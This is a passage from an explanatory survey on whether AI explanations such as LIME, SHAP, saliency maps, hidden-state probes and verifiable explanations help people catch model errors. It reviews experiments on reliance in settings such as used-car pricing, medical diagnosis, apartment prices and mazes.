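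An explanation can also teach her something new. In a set of reviews of Chicago hotels that researchers used to study deception, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake, because people who invent a review tend to name the city instead of a particular street or neighborhood. If she sees the word highlighted, she might work this out and get better at spotting fake reviews. But she might also invent a plausible story for a pattern that is only an accident of the data.

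### The income experiment

To test how much people's knowledge matters, Chen and colleagues asked 242 US adults to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from only that person's age and education. Participants also saw a prediction and a highlight on the feature that supposedly mattered most, both of which the researchers had made up.

For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B", which made the participants' knowledge about income almost useless. These participants agreed with the predictions 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who saw the real names. This fits the argument that people without relevant knowledge have little choice but to follow the model.

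Of the participants who saw the real names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often they agreed with each combination. The example given is a young person with a master's degree, but the figures also include the reverse case, an older person with only a middle school education.

| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
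| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.7% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.6% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.0% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows have the same prediction, so the difference of 7 percentage points must come from the highlight. Participants were slightly less willing to accept a high income when the supposed reason for it was the person's youth. But the prediction itself made a difference of about 60 points. These participants mostly compared the prediction with their own guess and paid much less attention to the explanation.

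The profiles were artificial and had no correct answers, so the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy. It shows that people use their knowledge to judge explanations, but not whether doing so helps them catch mistakes.

### What an ideal reasoner could learn

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a similar conclusion through decision theory. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how cases, outputs and correct answers are related and always makes the best decision that her information allows. Let *R* be how well she does on average, *X* the input, *Ŷ* the model's output and *Z* an explanation computed from the two. Then

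*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The explanation cannot improve her decisions, since she could have worked it out herself. If she has all of the model's inputs, even the output adds nothing, because she can make the best possible prediction from the inputs.

No real user makes full use of the information in front of them, and Guo and colleagues point out that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming this. They describe two kinds of people who could benefit. Some read the input imperfectly, like a doctor who overlooks a faint shadow on an X-ray until a tool highlights it. Others understand the case but choose badly, and they may use the model's output better if they can compare the highlighted features with their own understanding. Someone who knows nothing about the task or the model's record won't benefit unless the explanation directly includes the probability that the output is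 right.

The benefit to the doctor may have little to do with how the model works. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on fake reviews and found that even randomly highlighted words raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for real highlights. Perhaps people read the reviews more carefully.

An explanation could also include information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the model has been right when a feature such as "Chicago" was important. Calculating this requires cases with known answers, so the task does influence the explanation and the argument from the causal diagram no longer applies. This small-scale track record can help even a user who has no intuitions about the feature.

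### Unfaithful and unstable explanations

The explanations so far have described the model correctly, but in practice an explanation may be wrong, and a clash can then come from the explanation instead of the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from credit scoring. An explanation is *unfaithful* if it lists stable employment as a reason when the model doesn't use employment. It is *unstable* if running the tool again on the same model and applicant produces a different list of important features.

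SHAP explanations can be unstable. To score a feature, SHAP measures how much the model's average output changes when the tool fixes that feature at the applicant's value. It does this for every set of other features that could already be fixed, and takes a weighted average of the results. With 20 features, there are more than 500,000 such sets for each feature, so tools often estimate the score from a random sample, and different samples can rank the features differently.

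Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision, and Günther and colleagues cite research showing that a company can manipulate explanations to look harmless. The company may not even need to misdescribe the model. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected woman she would have been approved with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan. All of this is true, but the bank doesn't mention that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. So an explanation that contains nothing suspicious is poor evidence that the decision was right, especially if it comes from someone who would rather not change the decision.

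Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that some unfaithfulness is unavoidable. Many tools explain a complicated model by building a simpler stand-in. If people could understand the stand-in and it were completely faithful, they would already understand the original model, which would then need no explanation. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that such a stand-in is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

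This argument is probably too strong for explanations of a single decision, which only need to be faithful near one case. LIME's line fits the artificial loan model perfectly around 0.60, even though it is wrong about scores below 0.5. LIME can measure how well its line fits, and the theorem about LIME shows how good the fit must be before a clash reveals an error in the model. Tools could report the measured fit alongside the weights, because without it a surprised user cannot tell whether to suspect the model or the explanation.

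### A map that highlights the wrong pixels

Defenders of explanations have a good reply to the theorems about nearby errors. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. In the earlier example, a model had learned to recognize grass instead of cats. When it labels a photograph "cat", the map highlights only the grass. This seems to expose a fault in how the model judged this particular photograph. The label is then no evidence that the animal is a cat, so the user has an undercutting reason to doubt it.

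The reply is right if the map is faithful, but the map may not help her find the model's mistakes. Suppose that, of 100 photographs of animals on lawns, 90 show cats and 10 show dogs. The model labels them all "cat" because of the grass, and the map highlights the grass every time. The map looks just as bad for the 90 right answers as for the 10 wrong ones, so a user who sees only the label and the map should still think there is a 90 percent chance the animal is a cat.

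She has learned that this 90 percent comes entirely from how common cats are on those lawns. If she uses the model in a park where 90 percent of the animals are dogs, she should think there is only a 10 percent chance that the animal is a cat, whatever label the model gives. Without the map, she might have assumed that the model recognized cats and given its answer far too much weight. As with the fraud classifier and recent movers, the undercutting reason only takes her back to the base rate.

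She also needs to know that the highlighted pixels are irrelevant. This is obvious in a photograph, but there she can see the animal and hardly needs the map. If a model reads X-rays, the map might highlight a label in the corner showing which hospital took the picture. The label could be a fairly good predictor even though it isn't a symptom, because one hospital may treat much sicker patients than another.

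If she can run the model on edited images, she can test her suspicion by covering the label or pasting the animal onto a different background. If the output changes, it depended on something that shouldn't matter. This test is more convincing than the map because it doesn't rely on the map being faithful, but it still doesn't establish the right answer.

### Detecting errors from a model's internal computation

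LIME, SHAP and counterfactual tools usually change a model's inputs and observe its outputs. Researchers with full access to a language model can also examine its *hidden states*, the numbers it computes between input and output. A common method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the hidden states whether the model's answer is right. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already checked, so it does not depend on anyone's intuitions.

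This works only if the hidden states contain information about errors that isn't in the answer itself, and sometimes they do. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes could extract both the answer that a model was going to give and the correct answer. Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that this doesn't happen.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares a probe with other warning signs on models that write out their reasoning. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong solution as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

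| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.67 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.82 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.95 |
| Probe on the first step of reasoning only | 0.79 |

In 65 percent of the wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence but the probe gave a high error score. A user who relied on stated confidence would have had no warning of these errors. The score for the first step is striking because no error had yet appeared in the text. The probe may be partly detecting that a problem is hard, which would still make it useful for deciding what to check.

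In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to find where in the computation a mistake arises. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and replaced parts of it with components that do nearly the same job but whose internal features are easier to interpret. For each step of reasoning, they traced which features had influenced which others and drew the result as a graph. They then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

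On arithmetic problems, the classifier scored 0.92 and the best alternative method scored 0.76. On ordinary school mathematics problems, the classifier scored 0.70 and the best alternative 0.63. The signs of error differed so much between kinds of problem that a detector for one may not work well on another. In some cases the researchers corrected a faulty step by changing a single feature, which suggests that the feature was a cause of the error and not just a sign of it. They think the method requires too much computation for routine use.

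A classifier with these scores would give users many false alarms. To catch 95 percent of the wrong steps, it had to flag 37 percent of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80 percent in the school problems, which gives likelihood ratios of about 2.6 and 1.2. If 10 percent of steps were wrong, a flag would raise the chance of an error to 22 percent in arithmetic and only 12 percent in the school problems. A stricter setting would probably make each flag more informative, but it would miss more errors.

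In the same experiment, simple probes scored between 0.53 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The probe that scored 0.95 classified whole solutions instead of single steps, so the results suggest that it is easier to tell that a solution has gone wrong than to find the faulty step.

A probe can also detect a real error that makes no difference to the answer. For *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers secretly inserted errors into the material five models were reasoning from. A probe detected the errors almost perfectly, with a score above 0.98, but it did not predict whether they would affect the final answer. Like a clash with LIME, the probe's detection of an error was evidence of a problem, but not evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

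Correcting an error is also harder than detecting one. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that pushing the hidden states of two models in the direction a probe associated with correct answers did not consistently improve accuracy. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, one method of using the probe to trigger corrections made right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. For now, a probe's warning is mainly a reason to look for other evidence. Customers of a commercial language model usually cannot access its hidden states, so they would depend on the company to run the probe and pass on its warnings.

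## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Most users get a highlighted image, a list of features or a few sentences of reasoning rather than a probe's warning. Researchers have run many experiments on whether these explanations help people notice wrong recommendations.

An explanation can change how often people follow correct recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones. Overall accuracy combines these two outcomes. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people follow 70 percent of both its correct and its wrong recommendations. They follow 56 correct recommendations and reject 6 wrong ones, so they get 62 cases right. If an explanation persuades them to follow 90 percent of both kinds, they get 74 cases right but catch only 2 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 6.

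### Finding a flawed model

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. The researchers deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to answer "wolf" whenever it detected snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

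The developers also asked members of the public to choose between two classifiers that separated writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. The first scored 94 percent on the standard test and the second 89 percent, but the first relied on clues such as message headers and authors' names. On new web pages, the first scored 57 percent and the second 69 percent. People who saw explanations were good at picking the second classifier, even though it had the lower score on the standard test.

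These participants were auditing a model. An auditor can look at many cases with known answers and then reject the model altogether. The husky explanations were much less useful for judging whether a single output is wrong, as was the saliency map that highlighted the grass behind both cats and dogs.

Explanations may help even auditors only if they know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading cues in training data so they would know which models relied on them. They tested feature attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and lists of influential training examples. None worked well when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model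 did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), using a different measure, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. The students in the husky study had an easier task because the cue, snow, was easy to see.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people predicted the sale prices of individual apartments with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions from the formula, but only some saw how it worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

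On ordinary apartments, participants followed a transparent formula with two features no more closely than a black box with eight. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the formula's predictions. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced much too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the only cause.

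The fourth experiment suggests that people did worse with the formula because its details distracted them from the apartment itself. Some participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, participants who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't. With it, both groups moved further from the inflated price, and the difference between them disappeared.

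But those same details helped the researchers, who saw how much the formula added for each bathroom and worked out what kind of apartment it would get wrong. The participants could have worked this out from the same information, but mostly didn't. An auditor can turn a flaw into a useful warning about single cases if she can say when the model will err and in which direction, as in "This model overprices apartments with many bathrooms."

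### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

The apartment experiments used a model that was more accurate than its users, so people had little to gain by departing from it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an AI about as accurate as the participants on three tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either did alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

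Clinicians had similar trouble with an AI that researchers had deliberately biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. About half the clinicians saw explanations in the form of highlighted X-rays.

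Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. Healthcare Dive reported that a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased models seriously reduced accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers say their explanations clearly showed that these models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but that this did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

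The snow in the husky photographs was the same kind of clue, and most of the students used it. Some of the difference may be due to the questions, since the students had to say whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. A highlighted bone is also harder to interpret than highlighted snow, because the clinician has to realize that the model is using the bone as a sign of age.

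### Used cars and praise for students

Later experiments with language models separate the two outcomes more carefully. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable. Three independent experts had decided the correct answers. GPT-5.1 provided advice, and the researchers chose listings so that it was right exactly 75 percent of the time. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation of the advice.

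Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave advice that was right 80 percent of the time. Everyone worked with several formats: no AI, a label alone, a label with the relevant words of praise highlighted, a label with written reasons, and a label with both. The table combines the results for both groups.

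| Task and format | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Used cars, no explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Used cars, written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Praise, label only | 83% | 29% |
| Praise, highlighted words | 85% | 28% |
| Praise, written reasons | 86% | 23% |
| Praise, highlights and reasons | 88% | 22% |

In the car experiment, explanations clearly made people follow correct advice more often. People rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but this could easily be chance. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations, so a modest change in either direction could have gone undetected. Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points. In the praise experiment, written reasons made people follow both correct and wrong advice more often. These effects largely canceled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. Highlights made no clear difference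 to either outcome.

Overriding the AI was usually a mistake in the car experiment. Three quarters of the advice was correct, so overrides would have been right more often than wrong only if participants had overridden wrong advice at more than three times the rate of correct advice. Without explanations, they overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice and 30.1 percent of correct advice, a ratio of 1.3. With explanations, the rates were 37.7 and 25.4 percent, a ratio of 1.5. The experiment couldn't distinguish this improvement from no improvement.

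In the praise experiment, trained tutors who saw only a label rejected 34 percent of the wrong advice, compared with about 25 percent for the other participants. But the tutors also rejected more of the correct advice, so they were slightly less accurate overall.

### Experiments where people did catch errors

The most promising recent design uses a model whose mistakes are systematic, so people can learn to identify and correct for them. Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people an interpretable model of this kind. Some participants could discuss the model's explanations with a chatbot, and others had a question-and-answer tool. Both groups did significantly better than the model, with no difference between them. Both had help with the explanations, so we can't tell how much of their success was due to that help.

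Some results in medicine are also positive. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) with an AI's predictions and 82.7 percent when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The overall gain is encouraging, but it could come from dermatologists following more correct predictions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both.

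*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* reports a more direct success on some tasks that both the AI and people working without it got wrong. When people saw the AI's explanation for its wrong answer, they shifted towards the right one. Perhaps an explanation can get people to reconsider the evidence even when its conclusion is false.

Other medical experiments found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. Of 13 medical studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved performance,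 six found no effect, and two found that explanations made it worse.

Results outside medicine are also inconsistent, as Haag (2026) notes in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI advice helped people but explanations added no further benefit. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, mention what appears to be the same analysis, which found only nine suitable studies among hundreds.

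We should expect some of this inconsistency if explanations mainly make people follow more advice. Accuracy would rise in experiments where the AI is more accurate than its users and fall where it is less accurate, even if explanations never helped anyone recognize a mistake.

### Why people miss the errors

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or answer already seen. In the apartment experiments, everyone who saw the formula's prediction for the unusual apartments gave higher prices than people who worked without a model. Anchoring explains why wrong advice is harmful, but not why explaining the formula increased the harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had suspected that people who understood the formula anchored on their own forecasts of what it would predict. But when the researchers stopped asking for these forecasts in the fourth experiment, the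 people who saw the formula still did worse. Distraction by too much information fits that result better.

People may also pay too little attention to explanations. Kruschel and colleagues report only modest engagement with both of their assistants, and experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people check an explanation more when checking takes little effort or the stakes are high. In the praise experiment, though, people spent about 11 seconds per answer when they saw written reasons, compared with about 6 when they saw only a label, and they still followed more of the wrong advice. So attention alone is not enough to catch errors, at least when the explanation gives people nothing they can check.

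People may instead treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls one version of this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust incorrect advice. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which even explanations with no useful content increased trust.

Their own car experiment provides good evidence for this account. Half of the participants saw two separate assessments by GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications. The researchers had arranged for the overall advice to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not these assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants still treated it as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them increased the share of correct advice that people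 followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent, but reduced the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. This is surprising, because disagreement among models had a strong effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments. The display may not have made clear why a disagreement between photographs and specifications should matter.

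Pafla and colleagues found another sign that persuasive explanations can be harmful. They asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about short texts, and half of the answers were wrong. People who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations tended to do better. The group shown the lowest-rated type of explanation performed best, although overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Distrust helps when an AI is wrong half the time, so the result might not hold for an AI that is usually right.

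Explanations don't always persuade people. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for imaginary patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced their choices, but adding a simple list of important features did not increase that influence. How useful doctors said the explanations were was unrelated to whether the explanations affected their decisions. This is a good reason to be wary of evaluations that only ask users whether an explanation helped.

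*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment that gave job counselors at a European employment service a model predicting which newly unemployed people would stay unemployed for at least a year. Seventy-nine counselors also saw the six features that SHAP rated as most important, and 77 did not. The counselors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature whose effect conflicted with their own beliefs. Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew attention away from other relevant facts about the person. The results suggest that such a conflict can mislead users as well as warn them, but the evidence is not conclusive because the experiment randomized only six job centers rather than individual counselors.

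People might learn to read explanations better if they found out when they had been wrong, but the participants in the car experiment never found out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task, and only some of those included explanations. In most of the other experiments, people had no way to learn what a bad explanation looks like.

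### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Researchers often call reliance "appropriate" if a person follows the AI when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote *Explanations are a Means to an End*, objects to this definition in a discussion on a statistics blog. Suppose someone correctly judges that an AI is more likely to be right than they are and follows it, but the AI turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would call this over-reliance, although the person made the best decision they could. Someone replying to Hullman compares the decision to an even-money bet that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is a good bet even if the die lands on 5.

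In the car experiment, a participant who knew that the AI was right 75 percent of the time, but had no way to spot its mistakes, should have followed every recommendation. She would have scored 75 percent, higher than the best group's average of 66.9 percent. Yet by the usual definition, she would have over-relied on the AI whenever it was wrong.

But she would not have caught a single error. That is a problem if an organization employs her as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, even though she has done nothing unreasonable. The share of wrong advice that people reject is therefore a useful measure of whether they catch errors, but a low share does not prove bad judgment.

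*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating two kinds of loss. People can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, and they can fail to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they shouldn't. The framework measures both losses against a rational decision maker facing the same task.

A simpler calculation makes a similar separation for the car experiment. It estimates how well people would have done if they had followed the same share of the advice but chosen which advice to follow at random.

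| | No explanation | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all advice followed | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy if they had chosen at random | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Actual accuracy | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| Gain from telling cases apart | 3.7 points | 4.6 points |

About two thirds of the improvement came from following more advice. The remaining 0.9 points might reflect a slightly better ability to recognize mistakes, but a difference that small could also be due to chance.

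Researchers also disagree about what counts as reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's own first answer matched the AI's. In the praise experiment, people working without AI were wrong on 53 percent of the responses that the AI would have misjudged. People shown only the AI's label were wrong on 71 percent. The researchers counted all 71 percent as over-reliance, but people would have made most of those mistakes anyway.

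The obvious remedy is to record people's answers before they see the advice. Researchers then have to decide how to classify each change, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three methods. When a person's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong but the person's final answer is right, the traditional method counts this as appropriate reliance. A second method excludes it, and a third classifies it as "beneficial under-reliance". The lay readers of radiology reports improved in this way, so the second method would exclude one of the clearest cases of explanations exposing an error.

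Asking for an answer in advance can also change the behavior researchers want to measure. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants price all twelve apartments before they learned there was a model. This time, people who saw the formula were as good at correcting the model's mistakes as people who did not. Studying each apartment first probably made participants more likely to notice one with three bathrooms and a single bedroom.

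## Explanations that let a person check the answer

Participants in the apartment experiments could see how the formula had arrived at a price, but they could not tell from this what the apartment was worth. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations have this shortcoming. In their view, an explanation improves a decision about a single case only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the answer is correct. An accurate account of the model's reasoning may help someone auditing or debugging the model, but it rarely shows whether a particular answer is right.

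### A path through a maze

Their main example is an AI that answers yes or no to whether any route leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. A person who sees only the answer can either trust it blindly or solve the maze herself, in which case she didn't need the AI. If the AI also highlights a route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld compare the highlighted route to a *certificate* in computer science. For problems in the class called NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can check quickly even if finding it is very hard. Their example resembles coloring a map with three colors so that no two neighbors share one. A map of 50 countries has 3⁵⁰ possible colorings, about 7 × 10²³, and no known method is fast on every large map. But anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each border once. Mazes are easy for computers,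 so the analogy is about human effort, because a person takes much longer to find a route than to follow one.

Even a weak AI can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80 percent accuracy. The AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but she can always tell from its explanations when it is right. She accepts those answers and sorts the rest herself, so her accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent. Together they do better than either does alone, which is called *complementary performance*.

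If the highlighted route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is "yes". If it crosses a wall, some other route may still work, so the broken route doesn't prove that the answer is "no". It is only an undercutting reason, which removes the AI's support for "yes", and the person still has to solve the maze. An AI that answers "no" has no route to show, but it could highlight an unbroken line of wall that separates the entrance from the exit.

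An explanation can also help a person check an answer without verifying it completely. Fok and Weld conjecture that highlighting 90 percent of a route would still help, because the person would have little left to do. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asking 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, though the results varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoy thinking hard.

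Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is closest. Highlighting one route would not help a person much in checking the answer, but they conjecture that highlighting the shortest route to each exit would. This is true if the maze has no loops, because each exit then has only one route. In a maze with loops, the person would have to trust that the AI had found the shortest route to each exit.

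The same kind of explanation can let a person check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. A reader who asks where Albert Einstein was born can check the answer "Ulm" by reading one highlighted sentence in an encyclopedia she trusts. Fok and Weld contrast this with an invented film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The reader can see that the review contains this praise, but she has to read the rest to discover that the label is wrong.

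On this view, an explanation of a single answer doesn't have to be faithful to how the model reached it. People often reach an answer by intuition and come up with an argument for it afterwards, and others can still check that argument. The weights of a large linear model describe its computation exactly, but nobody can use them to check an answer by hand.

### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from experiments in which an AI gave people advice and explained it.

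| Complementary performance | Results | Explanations that allowed verification |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 0 |
| Yes, but also without explanations | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

The five successes came from a trivia quiz, questions about facts in Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. The three ambiguous results include Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews and law school questions.

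The pattern fits the thesis perfectly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how the experiments had turned out. The successes and failures also differ in other ways. Nineteen of the 21 failures used feature attributions, and none of the five successes did, so some other property of attributions could explain the failures. Two experiments that used multiple-choice questions about long texts allow a closer comparison. A written rationale did not produce complementary performance in one, but an interactive rationale did in the other.

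Fok and Weld admit that their thesis may seem self-evident. Someone who has verified an answer knows whether to accept it, so explanations that allow verification help. The more interesting claim is that *only* such explanations help, and the strength of this claim depends on what counts as verification. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can occasionally help by revealing a serious flaw, for example if a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. If every such clue counts as partial verification, the thesis is close to a tautology, because any explanation that helped people recognize mistakes would count as verification.

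The thesis is testable under a narrower definition, in which an explanation allows verification if a person can use it to check the answer reliably and with much less work than solving the problem. The thesis may then have exceptions, because a person who learns a model's systematic weaknesses, as people in Kruschel and colleagues' experiment may have done, could do better than the model without verifying any individual answer.

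### Answers that nobody can check in time

For many decisions, no explanation could let a person verify the answer at the time. Six of the 21 failures involved forecasts, such as a stock price, a loan applicant's repayment or a defendant's future behavior. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers who submit identical applications, but one defaults and the other repays. No explanation computed from the applications could show which borrower would default.

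Predicting someone's current income is different, because a payslip would show the correct answer. An explanation that shows how much weight the model gave to the person's education does not let anyone check the prediction, but one that included the payslip would.

A loan officer can still check a forecast's inputs, but even if they are all correct, the forecast could be wrong.

Verification also requires a person who can recognize a correct answer. Fok and Weld take this point from the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct solution. The group needs a shared system, such as arithmetic, and enough information to solve the problem. The member with the solution needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognize that it's right. For example, highlighting a route through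 a maze doesn't help someone who doesn't know the maze's rules.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the costs and benefits, though not necessarily consciously. They can follow the AI, which takes almost no effort, or they can engage with the task by solving it or checking the AI's answer. A simple version of this account is that a person checks if

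*e* × *r* × *s* > *c*

Here *e* is how likely she thinks the AI is to be wrong, *r* is the chance that checking would lead her to correct a mistake, *s* is what a mistake would cost her, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time and checking always corrects the mistake. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother to check.

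Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online workers. The workers had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. When the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

| What people saw or could earn | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route, small or medium maze | No clear effect |
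| Highlighted route, large maze | Lower than with the answer alone |
| Written directions ("left, up, right…") | No clear effect |
| Route that stopped at the wall it crossed, large maze | Lower than with the answer alone |
| Route that turned blue after crossing a wall, large maze | No over-reliance at all |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, large maze | Lower |

This is mostly what the account predicts. In a small maze, people can find the exit themselves about as easily as they can check a route. Written directions save little work because the reader has to trace each step on the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting to help in medium mazes too, but the effect there was too small to be clear.

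In the last study, workers chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller payment for a maze that also came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find how much workers would give up for the explanation. Workers valued a highlighted route about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they valued it about 19 credits more than written directions.

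Coloring the route blue where it crossed a wall eliminated over-reliance, but only 15 people saw this explanation, and each was given only about three wrong answers. It is also an odd explanation, because a program that can detect the crossing could reject the route itself. Designers who can detect a model's mistakes this reliably should have the program correct or withhold the answer.

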